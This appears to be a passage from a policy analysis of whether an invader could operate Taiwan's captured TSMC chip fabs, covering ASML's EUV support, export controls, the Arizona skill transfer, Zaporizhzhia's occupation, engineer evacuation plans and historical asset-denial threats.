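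Mirrors then carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer in a vacuum, since air and glass would absorb it. Only the German company Zeiss can make mirrors of the required quality. If one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its surface would deviate from its intended shape by no more than a tenth of a millimetre. According to TechSpot, each mirror has ultra-thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, which must reflect the light without absorbing too much of it. Vapour from the photoresist can contaminate these layers, so a poorly chosen photoresist could harm the optics.

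During each exposure, motors sweep the mask through the light, accelerating as hard as a car going from 0 to 100 kilometres per hour in a fraction of a second. Sensors measure tiny changes in position and temperature, and software corrects for them. Vibration from passing traffic can put the machine out of adjustment unless the machine is carefully isolated. Engineers keep recalibrating it because it must stay this precise for months.

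ASML provides software updates and spare parts, and about 10,000 of its customer-support engineers work twelve-hour shifts, day and night, in customers' fabs. They train for nearly a year before they can work on a machine unsupervised. Some of what they know is hard to write down. Gilli and colleagues describe an engineer who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and realised it was about to burst, which would have stopped the machine at once.

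Besits EUV machines, a fab needs equipment and materials from other foreign suppliers. Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the equipment that coats wafers with EUV photoresist and develops it. A few Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist. Only two or three companies make the blank plates for masks, including Hoya and AGC, which are also Japanese. Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the tools that inspect masks with EUV light. A fab that lost any one of these suppliers could eventually have to stop, even if its EUV machines still worked.

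ASML says it monitors every EUV machine in use, and there is no public record of a fab running one for long without the company's help, so nobody can say from experience how soon each part would fail. The times in the table are rough estimates inferred from how each part works, and they could be several times too short or too long.

| Need | What happens without support | Estimated time before serious trouble |
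|---|---|---|
| Calibration and diagnosis | Small errors spoil wafers, and staff may miss early signs of a fault | Days to weeks |
| Light source | Parts wear out and the collecting mirror gets dirty | Weeks to months |
| Spare parts | One missing part can stop the whole machine | Weeks to months, depending on stocks |
| Photoresist and other chemicals | Stocks run out or go off, and replacements need long testing | Months |
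| Main mirrors | Contamination slowly reduces the light | A year or more |
| Software | The last version keeps working, but nobody corrects faults or adapts it to new processes | Years for chips already in production |

The machines would fail at different times, and a captor could strip the broken ones for parts to keep others running, so output would probably decline gradually. A captor might also find spare parts and some of the engineers who service the machines in Taiwan, where ASML has one of its training centres. It is uncertain whether those engineers would work for an occupier.

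### Copying a captured machine

China might also try to learn enough from captured machines to build its own. Gilli and colleagues argue that this would be much harder than it sounds, mainly because all the parts have to work together. For instance, heat from the laser and vibration from the moving mask must not disturb the mirrors. ASML and its suppliers learned to manage this through decades of tests and failures, and no single engineer knows how to do all of it. A Chinese team that took a machine apart could see which parts ASML chose, but not everything ASML learned about making them work together.

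Chemicals and masks create a second problem, because their makers developed them together with the machine. If China copied the machine but not the photoresist, it would need a new round of testing and adjustment. TSMC's fabs already contain matching materials and detailed process records, so an invader of Taiwan would at first be better placed than someone who had smuggled out a single machine. The invader would face the same problem once the materials ran out.

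China's record with DUV machines supports the argument. Chinese engineers have had hundreds of ASML's DUV machines to study, yet Chinese companies still cannot match the immersion machines ASML sold in the late 2000s. They planned to deliver five of their own in 2026, but Gilli and colleagues consider these still in development. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times gave similar reasons for the slow progress, including the risk that a tiny misalignment causes errors throughout the machine.

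One weakness of this evidence is that Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's machines, so they had little reason to rely on worse domestic ones, and Chinese toolmakers got less practice in a working fab. A full cut-off would give the fabs a reason to use domestic machines and the toolmakers more of that practice.

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. According to The Economist, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but it had not yet produced any. *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a machine cobbled together from disparate parts and unfit for manufacturing.

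Outside estimates for a working Chinese EUV machine are later than the government's goal. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that put it no earlier than 2030. Most industry experts told The Economist that a fully functional machine could take a decade, though they conceded that China was moving faster than expected. ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years behind, but he has a commercial interest in persuading governments that selling older machines to China does little harm.

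Chinese researchers are also working on other ways to produce EUV light, though none is close to replacing ASML's machines. In 2024, a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology developed a source that makes plasma with an electrical discharge, and Tsinghua University is planning a facility for one based on a particle accelerator. Gilli and colleagues think it makes more sense for China to pursue new technology of this kind than to copy ASML, because ASML's experience would be less of an advantage.

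### The dispute over a missing machine

In 2026 American officials suggested that China might already have an EUV machine from ASML. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised the matter with the company's leaders in April. ASML responded with a document for officials in Washington, "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". In it, the company counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China.

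ASML added that it would automatically detect any machine that lost its connection or behaved abnormally, and that customers could not move one without its help. American officials, speaking anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had shipped special transport equipment and other EUV components to Chinese customers. They declined to show it and did not say they had proof of a working machine in China. ASML denied shipping anything made specifically for EUV.

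The public evidence favours ASML on whether a whole machine was shipped to China. Many industry experts told The Economist that this was highly unlikely, though some thought components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. On 2 July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his government was not investigating the claim.

If ASML is right that customers cannot move its machines without its engineers, China would probably have to run captured machines in Taiwan after an invasion rather than ship them to fabs on the mainland. ASML would notice if an invader disconnected the machines, but noticing would not prevent their use. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) discusses a Bloomberg report that ASML could shut them off remotely.

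### How long a captured line could run

For the first few months, a captor would depend on what was already in the fab. It would have any trained operators who stayed, some chemicals and parts, and masks for chips that customers had already ordered. If the machines survived the invasion and stayed calibrated, these might be enough to keep part of the line running. Yangtze Memory's survival suggests that a running fab does not shut down as soon as some of its suppliers leave.

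But an invasion would probably stop the fabs, and a captor would need the machine suppliers most when restarting production. Even TSMC reportedly relied on them to recalibrate its lithography machines after the April 2024 earthquake. After a long stoppage, even a short production run could therefore be difficult.

Keeping up yield for several years would be harder. Stocks of chemicals would run out, and substitutes could spoil wafers, as the bad photoresist did at TSMC in 2019. Broken machines would stay broken unless someone could make the missing parts. Small monthly losses would add up. At a hypothetical rate of 3% a month, fewer than half the machines would be left after two years.

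McKinney, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal to threaten the fabs' destruction, thinks this underestimates Chinese engineers. He argues that, given time, they would probably find a "good enough" solution, as they did with DUV machines "to the surprise of many". He considers the supply cut-off a poor deterrent because it does not make a long-term loss certain for China. He adds that public assurances that China could never run the fabs were almost an invitation to take them.

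SMIC made its advanced chips with continued help from ASML, so the DUV example does not fully support his argument. But he is right that a captured fab could be useful without performing as well as TSMC. Only 40% of the chips from China's best production line reportedly work, and the line uses an older process. If China could run a captured 3 nm line at the same yield, it would still get better chips than SMIC can make, and it might accept the cost for military computers or a national AI programme.

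The supply cut-off looks most effective at stopping a captor from moving to the next generation of chips. TSMC takes years to develop a new process, even with its suppliers' help. Without those suppliers, a captor could at most keep making the chips TSMC was making when the invasion began, while Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American fabs moved ahead. The captured fabs' chips could still be several years ahead of any others made in China.

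Sacks's argument is therefore strong if the aim is to stop China from leading the industry, but less certain if the aim is to deny China any useful chips in the first years after an invasion, when they might matter most to a war or an AI race.

### The MATCH Act and the cost of acting early

The MATCH Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress on 2 April 2026 with support from both parties, may soon provide a more direct test. It would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China. It would also require a licence for repairs, software updates and other technical help for machines already at designated Chinese facilities, and US policy would be to refuse those licences. Under the Senate version, allied countries would have 150 days to adopt similar controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made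 equipment itself.

The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. Three Republican committee chairmen in the House had called on Congress to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, and it was gaining support from lawmakers in both parties, but Congress had not yet decided whether to include it. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed".

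If the bill passes and ASML complies, Chinese fabs will have to run several hundred DUV machines without ASML's help. If their output falls sharply within a year or two, that would strengthen the case that cutting off supplies could cripple a captured fab, since EUV machines need even more care. If the fabs keep running, McKinney's view would look more likely, although success with DUV would not prove that China could maintain EUV machines.

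Some critics expect the Chinese fabs to adapt. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein predicts that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. Others give a similar warning in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a report by the Dutch technology news site IO+. An invader might do the same in Taiwan, where the machines are better.

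McKinney raised another objection to peacetime controls of this kind before the MATCH Act was introduced. He argued that a threat to cut China off frightens its leaders only if they still have something to lose. Each export control forces Chinese companies to find substitutes in peacetime, so a complete cut-off during a war would be less of a shock. Pham and Scholten, citing his work, make the same argument and recommend narrower controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

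The effect also depends on how well Chinese substitutes for foreign tools work. If they work well, Chinese companies would lose less from an invasion and be better able to run a captured fab. If they don't, McKinney writes, seizing Taiwan's chip industry might look like the only way to get ahead in computing. He concludes that export controls make it more important to threaten the fabs themselves.

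Supporters of the controls can reply that every advanced machine sold to China now increases what it can make later, including chips for weapons, and that China would probably pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their advice assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an invasion within two or three years might reasonably care more about holding back China's technology now than about keeping a threat in reserve.

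The argument over the MATCH Act also casts doubt on how firmly suppliers would refuse to help a captor. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and an even larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's. The United States has also been inconsistent. Pham and Scholten note that it lifted controls on chip-design software in July 2025 and eased the rules for Nvidia's H200 processor in January 2026.

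An invasion would probably unite these governments more than a trade dispute does, at least at first, but they would have to keep up a supply cut-off for years, and China could put pressure on them during that time. In 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked the company's exports from Chinese territory, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. If it held TSMC's fabs, China could offer scarce chips to any country willing to supply parts and engineers.

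## The engineers: evidence from Arizona and the captured Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

A captor would need people who could run the fabs, even if foreign suppliers kept helping. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, and 87% of them, or about 72,000 people, work in Taiwan, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some strategists expect many of them to leave or refuse to work after an invasion, and a few have proposed flying the most valuable ones out beforehand.

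There is no captured fab to study, so the nearest evidence comes from TSMC's effort to move its skills to Arizona, Chinese firms that hired Taiwanese engineers, and Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022.

### Skill that engineers cannot write down

A fab's software stores the recipe for each step, including its temperatures, gas flows and times, and sensors log what happened to each wafer. An invader who captured the computers and passwords would have these records but not the engineers' tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down.

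The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear case of tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. The design was public, but no laboratory got the laser working from written instructions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

In a fab, this kind of skill matters most when yield falls and the records don't show why. Suppose the share of working chips on a 3 nm line slips from 80% to 75% in a week. (The case is invented, but engineers do trace faults this way.) An engineer maps the failed chips and sees that they form a ring near the edge of the wafer, which suggests a step such as etching, where conditions can differ between the edge and the middle. She finds that most of the bad wafers went through the same etching chamber, but its sensors show nothing unusual. She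 remembers a similar ring a year earlier, just after technicians had replaced a worn part in another chamber. She asks them to check the same part in this one, and they find it slightly out of place.

An engineer without that memory could still find the fault by testing one possible cause after another. But a wafer may need weeks to pass through the remaining steps before anyone can count its working chips, so each wrong guess can delay the repair by weeks. When bad photoresist reached TSMC's Fab 14B in 2019, even TSMC's engineers noticed the problem only after yields had drifted.

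TSMC also lets its staff use their judgement. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says that its fab workers have "more autonomy to tweak dials to improve yield", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Continues Working Through US Staff Culture Clash*. Workers in Taiwan can also get help from the researchers who developed the process, because TSMC's laboratories are near its new fabs there but a 20-hour flight from Arizona.

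Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in an interview for The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026) that starting up a leading-edge process requires research and production to work so closely together that "it has to be in Taiwan". Once the process is stable, TSMC can consider moving it abroad. This suggests an established process would be much easier for a captor to run than a new one, because TSMC's engineers would already have solved most of its early problems.

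TSMC has not said which jobs are hardest to fill, but the length of its training courses gives a rough idea. *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, describes TSMC's courses for workers at its Arizona fabs. A course for manufacturing specialists lasts 11 weeks and requires no degree or experience with chips. Apprentices train for 12 to 18 months to look after pipes, wiring and chemical lines, and for 18 to 24 months to look after machines or processes.

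The hardest people to replace are probably the engineers who make the hundreds of manufacturing steps work together and those who trace the causes of falls in yield, because both need years of experience with one process. Senior lithography engineers are probably close behind. The researchers developing the next process would be just as hard to replace, but a captor that only wanted to keep making the current chips could manage without them for longer.

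### Moving the skill to Arizona

TSMC tried to transfer its expertise to Arizona under friendly conditions. It had support from the American government, help from its suppliers, and its own engineers, who could go home when their assignments ended.

TSMC still had trouble finding enough people. In July 2023 it said that production, planned for late 2024, would probably slip to 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that Mark Liu blamed an "insufficient amount of skilled workers" and said the company might have to fly in technicians from Taiwan to train local staff. TSMC was negotiating visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* reported that the company had told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei it needed its specialists for "a critical phase", the installation of its most advanced equipment.

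The engineers who went to Arizona also had to learn to work with Americans. The technology news site Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former TSMC employees from Taiwan and the United States. TSMC had moved hundreds of Taiwanese workers and their families to Phoenix, where the site was still under construction and the company was struggling to reconcile two working cultures. Fortune (2024) also reported disputes over safety and management, and said TSMC reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023.

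Not all of these problems concern tacit knowledge. A shortage of people to install machines delays a new fab, but the fabs in Taiwan already have their machines. An invader would also not need to negotiate with American unions or apply for American visas.

The first fab went on to do well. It started making trial wafers in April 2024, and C.C. Wei reported "a very good yield", according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. That October, Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said the yield was 4% better than at its plants in Taiwan, according to insideHPC's *TSMC in Arizona Announces Higher Yields than Fabs in Taiwan* (2024), which cited Bloomberg. Commercial production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, close to the original date. In July 2026 Huang said the yield was "as good as" that of TSMC's flagship fab in Taiwan, and Chen reported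 that the Arizona fab was contributing to profits.

All of these yield figures come from TSMC, which was receiving American subsidies and had customers to reassure. The early figure covered trial production, before the fab was running at full volume. Engineers in Taiwan had also spent years improving the 4 nm process before Arizona received it. But Apple, Nvidia and other customers would notice if many of their chips failed, and TSMC has since increased its investment in the site, so it is reasonable to believe that the transfer worked.

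It worked largely because TSMC sent its own people. World Journal says the first fab relied mainly on engineers from Taiwan when volume production began. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) says TSMC sent more than 1,000, most of whom were nearing the end of three-year assignments in May 2026. By July the site had more than 3,000 employees, so the Taiwanese engineers may have made up about a third of its staff.

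Arizona shows that TSMC's skills can move to another country in a few years if enough of its engineers move too. If about 1,000 experienced engineers can start a new fab and train a local workforce, China would need only a small part of TSMC's staff in Taiwan to cooperate to do something similar with the fabs it captured.

### What Chinese firms gained from Taiwanese engineers

Chinese chipmakers have recruited from Taiwan for years. The South China Morning Post cited a semi-official forecast that China would be short of 200,000 chip specialists by 2023, about one in four positions in the industry. Taiwan's government threatened to prosecute anyone who helped transfer its chip expertise to the mainland.

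Liang Mong-song is the best-known engineer to have made the move. He joined TSMC in 1992 and became a senior research manager, but left in 2009 and later went to work for Samsung. TSMC accused him of passing on its trade secrets, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then, Samsung had beaten TSMC to mass production of a new generation of chips.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was still struggling with its 28 nm process. The company began mass production at 14 nm in late 2019. Liang offered to resign in December 2020 during a dispute over another appointment, but stayed. In his resignation letter, he wrote that he and a team of more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years.

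Liang had reason to present his record favorably in that letter, but SMIC did later make 7 nm-class chips for Huawei. His experience probably saved SMIC years of trying methods that don't work. His share of the progress is harder to judge, because SMIC also had state money, thousands of other engineers and foreign machines that their makers still serviced.

Wuhan Hongxin, another Chinese chipmaker, shows that experienced people are not enough. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's former head of research, as chief executive, and it recruited many other engineers from TSMC. But its funding collapsed, and it closed in 2021 without reaching commercial production.

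Chinese firms can also learn TSMC's methods without recruiting in Taiwan. TSMC has run a 16 nm fab in Nanjing since 2018. *Star Hostage* (2025), an analysis of China's interest in the company, reports that engineers and support staff seem to move in significant numbers between TSMC's Chinese fabs and Chinese-owned ones. Those workers lack experience with TSMC's newest processes, but they would know some of its routines, which would help a captor fill gaps in the workforce.

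Recruitment has also become harder. A press report copied into *The TSMC Thread*, a discussion on a Taiwan web forum, describes Taiwanese engineers leaving Chinese chipmakers as the technology dispute with the United States worsened. One of them, Kevin Li, had eagerly taken a less prestigious job in China for a higher salary and the chance to explore new technology. Engineers like him chose to work in China and were free to leave, so they might still refuse to work for an invader.

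### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine is the closest recent case of an invader capturing a complex industrial site along with its staff. Russian troops seized the plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. Its six reactors can supply 5.7 gigawatts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has kept experts there since September 2022.

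Russia was well placed to run the Zaporizhzhia plant. Its reactors, which entered service between 1985 and 1996, are VVERs, a Soviet design. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, runs reactors of the same family at home, makes fuel and parts for them, and trains people to operate them. China has no such advantage with TSMC's fabs, because no Chinese company has run an EUV production line.

At first the Ukrainian staff kept the plant running under Russian guard. They still worked for Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear company, and some reactors continued to supply the Ukrainian grid. The last reactor stopped generating in September 2022, after shelling repeatedly damaged the plant's power lines. The next month President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to take over the plant, and a new Russian company began pressing the staff to sign contracts with it.

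The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called this pressure unacceptable and warned that stress and divided authority made the plant less safe. Russian forces had also briefly detained the plant's Ukrainian director, and human rights investigators later collected accounts of workers being beaten and tortured.

Many workers left, while others signed contracts with the Russian operator, which from February 2024 barred anyone who still worked for Energoatom. The IAEA reported at the time that the plant had about 4,500 employees, compared with roughly 11,500 before the war. The 4,500 included people sent from Russia as well as former Energoatom workers who had signed Russian contracts and taken Russian citizenship. The share of the original staff who agreed to work for the occupier therefore can't be calculated from the total, but it must be below 40%.

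That reduced workforce has prevented a nuclear accident, but the plant has not produced electricity for the grid since 2022. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that all six reactors were in cold shutdown at the end of November 2026. In cold shutdown, the nuclear reaction has stopped and the water around the fuel is below boiling point, but pumps still have to remove the remaining heat.

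Staffing is only one reason for this. The plant is on the front line, and it needs outside electricity for its pumps even when it isn't generating any. On 25 November 2026 it lost its only remaining power line and had to fall back on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. To save fuel, staff turned off the site's heating and ran most of the pumps only from time to time. The IAEA began trying to arrange its ninth local ceasefire so that repairs could start.

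The same line had failed on 20 August. Fuel ran so low that the plant was within days of losing all power, according to *IAEA ceasefire enables Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Ukrainian technicians were to repair the line once the area was cleared of mines. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) reported that the repair succeeded under a local ceasefire. In this case, Russia could not keep the captured plant connected to external power without help from the country it was fighting.

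Engineers had also repaired the plant's main power line by June 2026, after months of negotiations. They could not switch it on because a substation 100 km away was damaged, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026). Cooling is another obstacle because the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's water. Wells now provide enough for reactors in cold shutdown, but six reactors at full power would need far more.

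Rosatom has said it wants to restart the reactors. An American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 proposed restarting them under IAEA supervision, with Russia and Ukraine each receiving half the electricity. A year later, a restart would still have required a more secure power supply, more cooling water and enough qualified operators.

Zaporizhzhia is weak evidence that a captor could never run TSMC's fabs. If China conquered all of Taiwan, the fabs would no longer be on a front line, and China could repair the grid without an enemy's permission. A fab can also resume work in stages and sell whatever chips it makes, while a nuclear plant needs a grid that can take its power. And a captor could accept more risk with a fab, because mistakes would mostly waste wafers rather than cause a nuclear accident.

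The plant is better evidence about the workforce. Russia lost more than half of the original staff within two years, even though it had every technical advantage and many of the staff had homes and relatives in the nearby town of Enerhodar. Some who remained may have done so to prevent an accident, a reason TSMC's engineers would not have. But enough people stayed or came from Russia to do the essential work.

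### Plans to evacuate the engineers

In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that the US government had stepped up its planning for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan after Russia invaded Ukraine. Unnamed officials said it would consider evacuating TSMC's most skilled engineers in the worst case. A later Bloomberg report, republished in The Edge Singapore, described this planning as "purely hypothetical". There is no public evidence that Washington has a finished plan or a list of people to evacuate.

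Taiwanese officials showed little interest in evacuating TSMC's engineers. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told reporters that none of Taiwan's war games had included such an evacuation, according to the Taipei Times. Chen Ming-tong, who headed the National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that TSMC was more than its engineers. "TSMC is about a whole system, and you cannot simply relocate it," he said.

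Three months earlier, Ben Noon and Allison Schwartz's *An Operation Paperclip for Taiwan* (RealClearPolicy, 2022) had already proposed bringing "a couple of thousand engineers" to the United States once war looked imminent. They wanted to deny China the full value of the fabs and to staff a crash programme to build an American TSMC.

Richards (2025), in *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists*, gave a fuller version. He proposed that the United States and its allies discreetly identify the most important engineers and managers, especially in lithography, and agree with Taipei on a voluntary evacuation for them and their families. Research campuses in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe would receive them, with housing, schools and money arranged beforehand. TSMC's Arizona site could take some of the engineers.

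Both proposals are modeled on Operation Paperclip, in which the United States recruited more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians after the Second World War. The comparison is weak on the most difficult part, getting people out of a place under attack. Germany had already surrendered, and American troops controlled much of the country. The recruiters also had until 1959, whereas an evacuation of Taiwan might have only days.

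Yadav and Reason were more sceptical about evacuation in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. They thought that removing a crucial part of TSMC's staff could stop China from using the fabs well, even if the machines survived. But the plan would work only if the organisers could identify people who were irreplaceable, and if specialists from Chinese firms such as SMIC could not take over their work. Taiwan would also have to hold out long enough for the evacuation to finish. They concluded that it was unlikely to happen.

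### Numbers and time

The table shows how the size of the operation changes with the number of staff taken, assuming that each employee brings two relatives and each aircraft carries 300 people. Both assumptions are simplifications, and many employees would want to bring parents as well as a partner and children.

| TSMC staff evacuated | Share of its staff in Taiwan | People including families | Flights |
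|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | About 3% | 6,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | About 14% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 72,000 | All | 216,000 | 720 |

Airlines could move 2,000 engineers and their families given open airports and a few days' warning. Even the middle figure is possible in principle, since American and allied aircraft carried more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in a little over two weeks in August 2021. But the Taliban did not try to shoot those aircraft down, while China would probably attack Taiwan's airports and ports at the start of an invasion.

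There might be very little time. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) quote a Chinese analyst with naval contacts as saying that China's military aimed to complete a successful invasion within 14 hours. That is one person's account, and landing and supplying an army on Taiwan would probably take much longer, but the airports could still close in the first hour. Yadav and Reason suggest Japan and South Korea as destinations because they are close, but even a short sea crossing would be dangerous with the Chinese navy nearby.

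Organisers would therefore have to start the evacuation before the first attack, when nobody could be sure that one was coming. China has held large military exercises around Taiwan several times without invading. If the government evacuated the engineers each time, it would repeatedly disrupt TSMC's work and engineers would become less willing to go, but if it waited until it was certain of an attack, it would probably be too late to get them out.

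### Choosing the people

Evacuating TSMC's engineers has two aims, which require very different numbers of people. Keeping the company's knowledge alive outside Taiwan would take a group large and varied enough to teach others. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that about 1,000 engineers may be enough for one established process. Denying the knowledge to China would mean removing nearly everyone who could do certain essential jobs, because China could ask anyone left behind to take over.

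Removing a few thousand carefully chosen people might slow work on the newest process, since fewer people know it, but is much less likely to stop the older lines. TSMC runs many fabs day and night, so it needs several people who know each important job to cover holidays, illness and resignations. Removing 3% of the staff would leave about 70,000 people, including many with years of experience.

Choosing the names would also be difficult. An outside government could find senior engineers from their job titles and patents, but might miss the person whom colleagues call when a machine malfunctions. TSMC's managers would know better whom to include, but the company would have reason to refuse, because a list of its most valuable employees would be very useful to Chinese recruiters in peacetime and to Chinese troops after an invasion. The list would also have to be updated constantly as people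 changed jobs.

TSMC already moves some of its expertise out of Taiwan in peacetime. About 13% of its employees work outside Taiwan, although some of those are in China, and each group that goes to Arizona trains more people there. Longer and more frequent assignments abroad would preserve some of the company's knowledge without an emergency airlift, but they would do little to stop a captor from using the staff who remained in Taiwan.

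### Families, willingness and morale

An engineer's decision would depend heavily on who else could leave. Richards is right to include families in his plan, but he does not say whether that covers parents and siblings. An engineer who left them behind might worry that China would punish them. Others might want to stay and defend their country, or not believe that war was coming.

Some might also be barred from leaving. Taiwan's men serve as conscripts and then enter the reserves, and the government could stop them from going abroad during a war, as Ukraine did with most men aged 18 to 60. To let chip engineers leave, it would then have to exempt them by name. Families whose sons had been called up would see well-paid professionals board planes with their own children, which could damage morale.

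An American evacuation might also persuade people that Washington expected Taiwan to lose. Richards, however, argues that preparing in advance would strengthen deterrence and show commitment to the Taiwanese people. A quiet plan to help refugees might have that effect, but evacuating the most valuable workers on the eve of a war seems less likely to reassure the people who stayed.

Taiwan also has a long-term reason to object to an evacuation. Yadav and Reason point out that engineers who settled abroad might not return, even if Taiwan won. They also argue that an evacuation would reduce chip production when Taiwan needed money for the war. This objection is weaker, because fighting would probably stop the fabs anyway, but it would matter if the evacuation began early and the invasion never came.

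### Working for an occupier

Most of TSMC's engineers would probably still be in Taiwan after a successful invasion, so a lot would depend on whether they agreed to work. Richards warns that they could face "immense pressure to serve Beijing's interests", but offers no evidence of how they would respond.

Pay would persuade some engineers. Chinese companies have already attracted Taiwanese engineers with higher salaries, and after a conquest an engineer might have few other ways to support a family. China could also offer promotion to people who cooperated early. But an invasion that killed friends or relatives would make many engineers less willing than before to accept such offers.

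Threats can also produce skilled work. In October 1946 the Soviet Union forcibly moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families to its territory in Operation Osoaviakhim, which Richards mentions as the Soviet counterpart of Paperclip. Some of the specialists helped Soviet engineers understand the V-2 missile, and the Soviet Union flew its own copy in 1948. It later sent the Germans home, after its engineers had learned what they could from them. A captor in Taiwan might use TSMC's staff to train Chinese replacements, and would then depend on the original staff less each year.

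Yet fabs are unusually difficult to run by fear. A guard can check that an engineer is at work and follows the recipe, but cannot tell whether she is trying her hardest to find the cause of a fall in yield. Her Chinese supervisor might not know either, if he had never run the process. TSMC's yields also depend partly on engineers being willing to report mistakes and adjust machines openly, and engineers who feared blame might avoid both.

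The occupier would have the best chance of running an established process, because most of the work is routine and a few willing experts could supervise many others. Zaporizhzhia suggests that an occupier might lose more than half the workforce and still have enough people for basic operation. Developing a new process would be much harder, because it needs years of voluntary effort from researchers who could leave as soon as the borders opened.

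## Earlier threats to destroy prized assets: Swedish mines, Swiss tunnels, Gulf oil and the French fleet

An occupier that kept enough of TSMC's staff and found enough spare parts might be able to make useful chips in a captured fab. Some strategists therefore want Taiwan or the United States to be ready to wreck the fabs first. Governments have made similar plans for iron mines, railway tunnels, oil fields and a fleet.

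A plan to destroy a prized asset can deter an attack by persuading the enemy beforehand that it would not get what it wants. Once an attack has begun, the plan can also deny the spoils by keeping the asset out of the enemy's hands. Denying the spoils differs from deterrence by denial, because the attack itself may still succeed. Explosives can deny the spoils even if the enemy has never heard of them, but they deter an attack only if the enemy knows about them and believes someone will set them off.

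A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose an invader would gain C from the territory itself and A from the captured asset. The war would cost it K, and staying at peace and trading would bring it T. If it thinks there is a probability p that someone will destroy the asset first, it attacks when

C + (1 − p)A − K > T.

The invader acts on its own estimate of p, so a secret plan does not affect its decision, however thorough the preparations. Even if it fully believes the threat (p = 1), it still attacks when C − K is greater than T, because the invasion is then worthwhile without the asset.

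| Asset | Owner | Who would destroy it | Who knew beforehand | Effect on the enemy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish iron mines, Second World War | The Swedish state and a private company | Sweden | Germany | Germany never invaded, but had other reasons not to |
| Swiss rail tunnels, from 1940 | Mainly the Swiss state railway | The Swiss army | Germany, in outline | Germany never invaded; historians dispute why |
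| Gulf oil, from 1949 | Western oil companies, with rights granted by host states | American and British volunteers or forces | Selected officials and oil executives | No sign of any; the Soviet Union never invaded |
| French fleet, July 1940 | France | Britain | France, which did not believe it | No sign of any |

### Sweden's iron ore

Germany's steelmakers relied on ore from northern Sweden. Its high iron content saved them coal, labour and furnace capacity, all of which were scarce. A company owned jointly by the Swedish state and a private firm ran the main mines, around Kiruna and Gällivare.

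Sweden let Germany know that it would wreck the mines if German troops invaded. McKinney and Harris, who want Taiwan to make a similar threat, cite this as a precedent. Their source is *A test of neutrality*, a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a diplomat who had negotiated Sweden's wartime trade. Hägglöf was well placed to know what Sweden told Berlin, but he had reason to present its policy as a success. McKinney and Harris do not describe any preparations at the mines or cite German records showing that the threat influenced Hitler.

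In April 1940, soon after German forces landed in Norway, a New Zealand newspaper printed a prediction that Germany would reassure Sweden for a month and then attack "when the ice melts" to seize the ore field (Manawatu Standard's *Bluffing Sweden* (1940)). Germany never attacked, and the threat to destroy the mines may be part of the reason.

But Germany could get the ore without a war. Sweden sold Germany around ten million tonnes in a typical year and let German troops cross its territory by rail. In the model's terms, T was high, and C was low because Germany had little interest in the territory apart from the ore. The threat probably helped by ruling out the one option that might have looked better than trade, taking the mines intact and no longer paying for the ore.

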